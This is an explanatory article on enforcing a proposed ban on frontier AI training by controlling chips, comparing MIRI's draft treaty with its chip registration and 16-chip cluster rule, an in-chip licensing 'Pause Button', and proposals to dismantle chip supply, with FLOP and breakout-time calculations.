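# Compute denial as a way to enforce a ban on training frontier-scale AI models

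## What a training ban forbids and how denying chips would enforce it

Compute denial is a way to enforce a ban on training very large AI models. Such training needs thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months, so an authority that keeps them from would-be violators can stop forbidden training before it starts. "Compute" means computing power, and "compute denial" is a descriptive label, as the literature has no settled name for the approach. The ban is still a proposal. Its advocates want developers not to build AI systems more capable than people, because they fear such systems would escape human control.

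### Training runs and the chips they need

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, and the software calculates how to shift each parameter slightly to improve the model's output, then applies the changes. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for policing such runs.

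Developers train models in stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates pretraining, which produces a raw model of text, from the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Further training of an existing model is called post-training. Running a finished model to get answers is called inference. Inference does not change the model's parameters, and a training ban does not forbid it.

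AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that both training and inference use. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, names Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the leading examples. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the common reference point for computing capacity. It performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A site with a capacity of 100,000 "H100-equivalents" can do as much arithmetic as 100,000 H100s, whatever chips it holds.

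Analysts give the size of a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The count follows from the hardware:

**FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts the usual figure for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 1,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^17, operations per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

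Training compute can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector with access to both the chips' records and the model's specifications could check one against the other.

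A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would need some 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers divide the work among many chips. This is hard because the chips must exchange results at nearly every update before they can continue, which requires very fast links between them. Shavit distinguishes AI chips from gaming processors partly by the speed of these links. Training for longer is also a poor substitute for using more chips. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

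Turned round, the formula shows how many chips a violator needs. At 40 per cent utilisation the H100 counts are roughly these:

| Size of run | Finished in 30 days | In 90 days | In 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 970 | 325 | 108 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,700 | 3,250 | 1,080 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 97,000 | 32,500 | 10,800 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 970,000 | 325,000 | 108,000 |

The choice of limit thus determines how small a collection of chips enforcers must track. A limit of 10^26 requires them to track owners of ten thousand chips or more, while a limit of 10^24 extends this to anyone who can run about a hundred chips for nine months.

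### Where the line would fall

A training ban forbids training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP, called the training threshold, or allows them only with approval. Several governments already use such thresholds to impose reporting and safety duties rather than bans. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order also asked owners to report any computing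 cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, in an early attempt to register hardware as well as models.

Crossing the thresholds in these three measures triggers duties, but none of the measures forbids the training. A ban at the same thresholds would be far more drastic. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 published models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which has the most detailed text of any proposed ban, would set its limit lower, at 10^24 FLOP.

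Current frontier runs use far more compute than that. The largest runs of 2026 seem to use around 10^27 FLOP, though the evidence is thin because developers usually keep the figure secret. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a *New York Times* count of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Claude Mythos used around 10^27, which he inferred from the company's total supply of computing power. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26, but warns that this estimate rests on vague statements by xAI.

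Not every leading model is so large. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that Anthropic has proposed since June to lower the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish's figure includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for larger runs behind the strongest models, and halved an earlier estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. An outsider's estimate of a secret run can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which is a bigger problem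 for enforcing a treaty than for tracking a trend.

What a FLOP threshold means also depends on how operations are counted. Halving numerical precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic would reach a threshold in about half the time the table implies. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP at any precision, but a legal text would have to choose its own rule. It would also have to count post-training, since otherwise a violator could take an existing model and improve it without limit.

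Before the final training run that produces a named model, developers run experiments at many scales, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release, as Epoch AI explains. Each of these steps may stay below a per-run threshold and so fall outside the ban. A chip shortage slows them all, so denying chips can limit development that the ban itself may not cover.

### Before, during and after a run

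Denial works before a training run by preventing the would-be trainer from getting enough chips, or by allowing access to them only under supervision. Detection works during a run, when inspectors, sensors or informants discover it and someone has the power to shut it down. Penalties come after a run. Those responsible face fines, prison, sanctions or military force, and the prospect of this is supposed to deter the next attempt.

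The case for stopping a banned training run before it finishes is that a court can punish the person who trained the model but cannot recall copies of it. A trained model is a file, and Shavit observes that people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, because inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. Inspectors can prevent this if they detect the run in time and are able to act on what they find.

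Deterrence also depends on whether the violator fears being caught. Shavit's design assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A good chance of discovery is enough to deter such a party. It is not enough to deter a government that has decided to train regardless, or a group that expects to be gone before it can be punished. Denying chips works on them as well, because a training run without the chips it needs will fail even if its organisers don't fear the consequences.

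Denying chips burdens people who have done nothing wrong, which the other two methods mostly avoid. The chips that could train a forbidden model also run hospital software and chatbots, so a rule that withholds them prevents all their other uses too.

In practice, the three methods support one another through breakout time, the interval between deciding to break the ban and completing a forbidden model. A violator with 1,000 unsupervised H100s needs about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 100, it needs more than nine months, which gives inspectors ten times as long to detect the violation. Partial denial is therefore useful as long as inspectors are looking for violations.

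### Who might break the ban

Shavit expected law-abiding companies to comply with training rules, and named criminals, negligent companies and rival governments as the likely violators. Four cases are worth considering separately, because a measure can work well in one and be nearly useless in another.

A company is the easiest potential violator to police. It has premises, bank accounts and staff who might talk, it buys chips through ordinary commerce, and its own government can demand records and impose criminal penalties. Competition tempts companies to exceed the limit. A firm that believes its rivals are cheating, or that interprets the threshold in its own favour, may do so without thinking of itself as a lawbreaker.

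A private group, such as a criminal gang or committed enthusiasts, has less money and more reason to hide. Whether such a group is a concern depends almost entirely on the ban's compute threshold. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the 10,800 chips needed for a nine-month run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $370 million, not counting servers and electricity. The 108 chips needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period cost under $4 million, which many wealthy individuals could afford.

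A state that breaks its own promise is harder to catch. It may legally hold many chips, it controls the police who would otherwise investigate, and it can have professional hackers attack the monitoring equipment. Outsiders must verify its conduct using whatever access the agreement gives them. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty about American missiles.

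A state outside the ban admits no inspectors and breaks no commitment by training a large model, so members can only restrict what it buys, monitor it from outside, and threaten it. Denying it compute means controlling chip exports and the machinery for making chips. If the state can make enough chips itself, these controls can no longer keep it from getting the compute it needs.

### Why chips are the lever

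AI development requires data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models without using them up, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues identified four properties that make chips suitable for regulation.

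Large-scale compute is *detectable* because it occupies big buildings and draws a lot of power. Epoch AI's method for estimating power, which includes servers and cooling as well as chips, gives nearly 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, the 32,500 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP draw about 45 megawatts. The 108 chips needed for a slow run of 10^24 FLOP draw only 0.15 megawatts, so detection quickly becomes harder as the threshold falls.

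Compute is *excludable* because a chip held by one owner is unavailable to others, and a seller can refuse to deliver it. It is *quantifiable* because chips have known speeds, so the formula above converts their number and running time into FLOP. An inspector who can count the chips can do this much more reliably than an outsider estimating the size of a secret run. Finally, its *supply is concentrated*. A handful of firms control key steps of production, and a single company in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading AI chips, so a rule that binds a few suppliers can reach almost every buyer.

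None of the four properties shows what a chip is computing. Shavit stressed that harmful and beneficial training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, and compared the problem with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Shavit mainly proposed a way to detect violations. Chips would occasionally record snapshots of the model held in their memory, owners would keep transcripts of their training runs, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against the transcripts. Supply controls would support this system by preventing anyone from stockpiling chips outside it.

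Both works set out the reasons for governing AI through its hardware before the present debate about bans, and neither argued for a general ban on frontier training. Sastry and colleagues offered policy options on which they disagreed among themselves. Shavit worried in 2023 about the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold, many without the security features that the scheme required. By late 2025, on Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and could perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour at 40 per cent utilisation. A ban that began now would have to deal with the chips already in such data centres as well as with new sales.

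Denial can enforce a ban only so far as five conditions hold:

1. The enforcers can find the chips that already exist and keep count of new ones.
2. They can keep chips, and the means of making them, from states and groups outside the ban.
3. They can hold the chips that remain in permitted hands to permitted uses, so that a data centre licensed for inference does not quietly train a forbidden model.
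4. The compute that a dangerous model requires does not fall so fast that small, uncontrolled stocks of chips become sufficient.
5. Detection and penalties cover the runs that denial fails to prevent.

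## The case for registering chips and gathering them in inspected sites

The most detailed plan for meeting these conditions would keep AI chips running, but only in places that inspectors can reach. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it as members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would sign the agreement first, and other states would join them.

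The argument for registering chips starts from the premise that nobody can tell from the plan of a training run what the finished model will be able to do, and that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. The limit therefore has to apply to something inspectors can measure beforehand, and the best candidate is the amount of computation. To measure that, inspectors must know where the chips are and have access to them. Destroying the chips would also prevent forbidden training, but it would end their other uses and remove a reason for states to join. Under the draft, only members may own AI chips in dangerous quantities, and they may keep using them to run existing models.

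The plan would impose heavy burdens, which its proponents justify by the size of the danger. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible has little reason to accept the plan.

### Three limits on training

The draft agreement bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP. The cap for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Developers need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

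Getting approval would be laborious. The developer would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to consent in writing. An insurer in Ohio that wanted to train a claims model with 10^23 FLOP would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written consent. During the run, the coalition's technical staff could demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities worried them. They could also exempt work they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and let it exceed 10^24 FLOP.

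The draft also counts operations either at face value or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains no extra allowance by switching to faster 8-bit arithmetic.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a thousandth of what the largest runs of 2026 seem to use. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published alongside the draft, estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open models from 2025, already exceed the ceiling, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

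The team does not claim to know how much training compute is dangerous. Developers can predict how a model's statistical error will fall as they add compute, but that error is not a precise guide to the model's abilities, and the prediction holds only while methods and data stay the same. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. It describes the ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the ban begins.

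The fog argument supports a ceiling well below the frontier, but it gives no reason to choose 10^24 operations over 10^23 or 10^25. Timing is a more specific reason for a low number. The team imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication, when better methods would achieve more with the same number of operations. The draft lets the technical body's director change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could prevent a lower ceiling from lasting.

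The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By the authors' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, and no treaty can undo their release. Under the draft, people could keep using them, and the limit is meant only to prevent large modifications.

This leniency assumes that nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. The authors judged in 2025 that nobody had. If someone trains one before the ban begins, they write, governments will have to control inference too, which would take more intrusive measures.

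### What chip owners would have to do

The duty to register applies to any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify, as does a single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia machine.

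Each member state would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find all such clusters, count the chips and bring them into declared facilities. Within that time it would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and how they are connected. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

Anyone who wants to move registered chips, even within one country, must give 14 days' notice. The technical body has to approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until inspectors have supervised their destruction and issued a certificate, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could write off a thousand chips and repair them somewhere else. One proposal is for governments to buy broken chips to remove the temptation.

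Governments could gather chips without nationalising them. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. The facilities must be few enough to inspect, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Governments could compensate owners, buy the chips outright or offer cheap electricity to those who cooperate.

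A register alone would show only where chips are supposed to be. Inspectors at a declared site can count them, watch how their owners use them and check that idle ones are switched off. Gathering chips in a few known places also makes it easier for other states to disable them by military force, and a government that expects this has less reason to break its promise. Secure monitoring features built into chips could one day make gathering unnecessary, but in 2025 this was expected to take another two to five years.

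Groups of chips at or below the limit may stay where they are, so long as nobody combines them, links them or rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring. States need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of such chips. A register of every chip was considered but rejected, partly because few chips outside the clusters are expected to be missing once the clusters are registered. Supervision of new chips would begin at the factory.

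### Why sixteen

The authors assume 8-bit training, which doubles an H100's speed to about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 50 per cent utilisation. A cluster of 16 chips then has this speed:

**16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second**

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The banned quantity, 10^24 FLOP, takes a hundred times as long, or 730 days. These assumptions favour the violator. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, the same cluster would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

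The limit of 16 is meant to make forbidden training on unregistered chips too slow to be worth attempting. MIRI points out that a two-year run would be longer than any so far and that someone might notice it. If a violator stopped after nine months, about the longest run that Epoch AI considers economical, the cluster would have done roughly 3.7 × 10^23 operations, a little over a third of the ceiling.

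The cluster rule is much less effective at enforcing the lower limits. An unregistered cluster can pass 10^22 FLOP in a week, which the proposal treats as a tolerable risk, and the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Passing the post-training limit matters more because the violator starts from a finished model, on which someone else may have spent far more than 10^24 FLOP. A group with half a million dollars and a downloaded model could complete a forbidden post-training run without owning enough chips to have to register.

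Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, and the authors chose this limit partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. Hardly any individuals own that much hardware. A few old games consoles would not reach the limit, and 25 gigabits per second is faster than a home internet connection. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Academic groups with slightly more than that would have to register alongside the large companies.

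A limit below 16 would close some of the gap in the post-training rule, and the authors mention eight as a possibility. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor even clusters of 16.

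The 16-chip threshold is far below the scale of frontier training, since 16 chips would need about a thousand years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The threshold follows from the proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and rises in proportion to it. With the same two-year delay, a ban at 10^25 FLOP could leave clusters of 160 H100s unregistered, and a ban at 10^26 could leave clusters of 1,600. For someone who thinks the danger starts at 10^26, the cluster rule is therefore a hundred times too strict.

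The calculation also assumes that a violator uses one cluster. A violator could instead spread a run over many small clusters. The draft forbids this, but inspectors might miss it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends limiting a cluster's memory as well as its computing capacity, among other countermeasures.

### Why owners of old chips must register too

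Governments could spend less by inviting owners to register their chips voluntarily, or by ignoring the chips already sold and tracking only new ones.

The authors reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and anyone planning a forbidden training run would have the strongest reason to. Even if every honest owner cooperated, China and the United States would still suspect each other of hiding chips. Each might then start a secret project for fear that the other had one.

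A better argument for tracking only new chips is that the existing stock will soon be a small share of the world's computing power, because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years and factories keep making more. The counterargument is that the number of unsupervised chips matters rather than their share, because a forbidden training run needs the same number of chips however many others exist.

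The case for registering existing chips as well as new ones holds up, at least for a ceiling of 10^24 operations. If one in a hundred of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 escaped the register, 200,000 would be missing. At the speed of H100s and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. At a tenth of that speed, they would need a day and a half. The case weakens as old chips wear out, because a register of new chips alone would eventually cover most of those still working. But the proposal is meant to provide protection from the first day, and it assumes that the compute needed for a dangerous model will keep falling in the meantime.

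Manufacturers could try to locate old chips without a search by sending out a software update that makes each chip report its location, but an owner who wants to hide chips could decline to install it. The authors therefore treat such updates as a supplement, useful mainly against private individuals.

Earlier treaties give some reason to think that registration and inspection can work. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 gave one another inventories of their capital ships. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Both treaties covered government property that was large and easy to count, whereas private companies own most AI chips and a single server fits in a van. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match because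 it covers private industry, and Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring American firms to comply with it.

### The timetable and the politics

An appendix to the draft agreement sets out the order in which governments would bring clusters under supervision, starting with the largest. The middle column of this table shows how fast a cluster of each size could reach the ceiling if, as the authors assume, it runs 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation.

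| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadlines fall at about the time an owner who began a forbidden training run on the first day would finish it. The largest clusters could finish one in hours, so the plan depends on preparation. Governments should already know where every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents is when the agreement starts, and they would send staff to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Because most chips are in relatively few large facilities, the early steps would cover most of the world's computing capacity.

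The timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to gather all clusters down to the 16-chip limit. Together, the two passages suggest that the authors expect governments to miss the legal deadline for the smallest clusters by more than a year. They also see a drawback in gathering clusters in order of size, because it gives states more time to hide chips.

The authors do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They outline one hypothetical route, which they do not recommend over others. It would begin with a joint American and Chinese declaration against certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on power grids, while each country starts to track its own chips. The two governments would next set up secure channels between officials, confidentially disclose their most consequential systems to each other and give notice of large training runs. They would then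 negotiate binding limits and test inspection methods together before signing the full agreement.

They also wrote that the political will did not exist as of mid-2025, when neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. MIRI replied to this objection in May 2026 that many policies lack support until they suddenly have it, and that a near-disaster or a surge of public feeling could change minds quickly. The reply shows that the politics could change, but it gives no reason to expect them to change in time.

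The technical claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* depends heavily on timing. Its authors believe the agreement would be sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. The version published in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, repeats both statements and keeps the same training limits and 16-chip rule, although developers had by then had eight more months to improve their methods.

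The larger revision, made before the November 2025 text, changed who would be in charge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* assigns inspection to a new international agency. A council of fifteen states oversees the agency and decides most questions by majority vote, and a developer who hears nothing from the agency within 30 days may normally go ahead. The later draft puts the United States and China in control, each with a veto, and relies more on their intelligence services. It is easier to imagine either country signing this version, but the rules can be tightened only when both agree.

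### The Compute Pause Button

Five months before MIRI's draft appeared, a group of mostly independent researchers proposed putting the controls inside the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a standing power to stop large training runs everywhere by restricting access to compute.

Under a licensing system, each chip receives a budget of operations. When the chip has used up its budget, it shuts down or slows drastically until its owner obtains a new licence. The owner can load the licence from a physical device, so the system also works for chips with no internet connection. The authority normally renews licences automatically, but it can pause training by stopping renewals.

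The group would also add controls on supply. Manufacturers would give every powerful chip a permanent identifier and enter it in a global registry, which would record each change of ownership. Cloud companies would check who their large customers are. Governments would license exports and set annual production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines.

The technology is the weak point. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could deliver a basic licensing system within a year as an update to existing chips, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all of the chip's activity. Nobody has built one that is ready for use, and the group expects the research to take several years.

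Counting operations chip by chip also makes it hard to permit ordinary use without permitting a large training run. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a licence that lets 10,000 chips answer customers' questions for a year also lets them complete a joint training run of 10^26 FLOP. The group recognises that a violator could divide a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. One remedy it describes, which needs hardware that does not yet exist, is for the sealed processors to attach a running total to every intermediate result they pass on, so that the final figure covers the whole run.

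MIRI's draft avoids this dependence by using human inspectors, who can enter a data centre full of present-day chips. This is why it requires chips to be located and brought together. The Pause Button doesn't include moving existing chips into designated sites. Its registry begins at the factory, and it would reach older chips through updates or added hardware. An owner who refuses the update is a serious problem for the Pause Button, whereas under MIRI's plan the police can seize the chips if they can find them.

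The two proposals also differ on the compute limit. MIRI sets it at 10^24 FLOP and derives its cluster rule from that. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of a ceiling that regulators have discussed, and would have experts revise the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This makes their scheme more adaptable, but without a number nobody can work out how many chips it could safely leave uncontrolled. Production quotas are central to their Pause Button proposal, whereas MIRI's draft makes them an optional power of the governing council.

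Both plans rely on compulsion, and Al Ramiah and colleagues write that "voluntary measures will not suffice". This agreement carries less weight because Al Ramiah's group took most of its mechanisms from a 2024 paper by Scher and a colleague at MIRI. The plans could also be adopted one after the other. MIRI's authors want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant controls for chips, and would allow more uses with fewer inspections once these work.

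In 2026, Koopmanschap and Otto Barten wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper comparing eight proposals for an off switch or a verified treaty. *Is a pause enforceable?*, the post announcing the paper, suggests that every such policy may have a "breakdown point", a size of training run or chip cluster below which governments cannot enforce the rules. MIRI thinks inspectors probably cannot monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably. If so, the limit in MIRI's own draft is below the breakdown point.

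## The case for having fewer chips at all

MIRI's plan would leave millions of AI chips running under inspection, which some supporters of a ban think is too dangerous. Inspectors can report that a data centre is breaking the rules, but they cannot stop the host government from expelling them and taking the chips. A company could also hide forbidden training behind the work it has declared. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* partly concedes the point, stating that its methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones.

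The stricter position is that the world should have far fewer AI chips, or none. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose organisation Evitable campaigns against the race to superintelligence, argued in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* (2026) for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in chips missing from official records, perhaps at well above the market price. An agreement between the United States and China that each side could verify might be enough to get other countries to join.

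Krueger presents getting rid of the hardware as a way to avoid the choice he sees in public debate, between a government that spies on everyone and terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Dismantling it might require surveillance of people who have worked in the chip industry, but not of the whole population. He expects worse outcomes if governments wait. If dangerous AI gradually becomes cheaper to build, they will watch their citizens ever more closely, and if a disaster surprises them, they may bomb data centres and risk a world war. The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* found Krueger's proposals more troubling when considering how governments would enforce them.

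### Breakout time

The main argument for cutting the number of chips is that it lengthens breakout time and so gives other governments longer to react to a violation. Suppose a state has joined a ban, holds 100,000 H100-equivalents in inspected data centres, and then quits. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about a month:

**10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days**

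A state with no chips and no chip industry would have to build both before it could start training. MIRI researchers estimate that this "might take a decade or more" if governments had dismantled the existing chips and their supply chain. That would be more than a hundred times as long as a state that already had chips would need.

A stock of 100,000 chips is also modest, since the largest known data centre could finish the same run in two days. The table gives breakout times for other stocks and run sizes, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

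| H100-equivalents held | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |

Cutting the stock of chips to a tenth makes a breakout take ten times as long, but better training methods shorten it. MIRI cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years of progress would nearly cancel a tenfold cut in chips.

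The 29-day estimate could be too high or too low. Faster 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the time, and a government could prepare its code and data in secret before it quit. But chips that serve customers may be in several places with slow links between them, which would make training take longer. MIRI's draft would let inspectors require slow links for this reason, so a state that wanted to train would have to rewire its data centres first.

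### How fast others would respond, and to what

Whether 29 days is too short depends on what other governments can do in that time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes responses that escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. Sanctions seldom change a government's course within a month, so the coalition would have to turn to sabotage or force almost immediately. The draft agreement also requires a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters. A state that ignored this duty could complete twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

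In MIRI's favour, a government whose chips sit in a few known buildings is exposed to attack for the whole month, and that threat may be enough to deter most countries. The threat is much less convincing against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. If either quit, the other would be more likely to restart its own training than to attack. The MIRI team itself warns that a state may "dash for the finish line", and that others with chips may join the race if they doubt they can stop it. They could not join so quickly if nobody had chips.

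A long breakout time helps only if other governments use it. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments failed to stop it from testing a bomb more than three years later, in October 2006.

The argument also depends on how large a training run must be to be dangerous. Developers had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, so a state that trained at that scale with ordinary methods would probably produce nothing new. It would need better methods or a larger run to go further. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the state with 100,000 chips 292 days, which gives diplomacy and sanctions some chance to work.

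The same state could finish a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and no government could organise a response that quickly. MIRI's confidence in inspected data centres therefore makes sense only while a dangerous run remains far larger than the ceiling. Anyone who thinks a run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is already dangerous has a strong reason to side with Krueger.

The estimate of a decade is also open to question. It reflects how hard the supply chain is to copy, and *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise estimates that copying it would take over a decade even for technologically advanced countries. But a country that had closed its factories would still have engineers who remembered how to run them. It might also settle for older and slower chips, and Krueger admits that controls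 become harder to apply as they extend to older chip technology.

Phones and laptops are a harder problem, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, uses some of the same equipment to make phone processors. Krueger says consumers would mainly give up AI, because other devices have improved little in recent years. A reader of his post asked whether he meant to shut TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect phones and laptops to stay in production. If the factories stay open for phones, they keep machines and staff that could return to making AI chips, which makes the breakout time much shorter than a decade. Getting the full decade would mean closing plants that the rest of the electronics industry relies on.

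### Ways to reduce the stock

The mildest measure is a cap on yearly production. MIRI's draft would let its governing council set a cap high enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth, but too low for any state to build up a reserve. In the long run, a cap fixes the total stock of chips, which equals yearly production multiplied by the years a chip stays in service. If chips last five years, producing 20,000 H100-equivalents a year will sustain a stock of 100,000. Lowering the cap to 2,000 a year would lengthen the breakout time for 10^26 FLOP from 29 days to 292, but the full benefit would take five years to arrive, as older chips went out of service.

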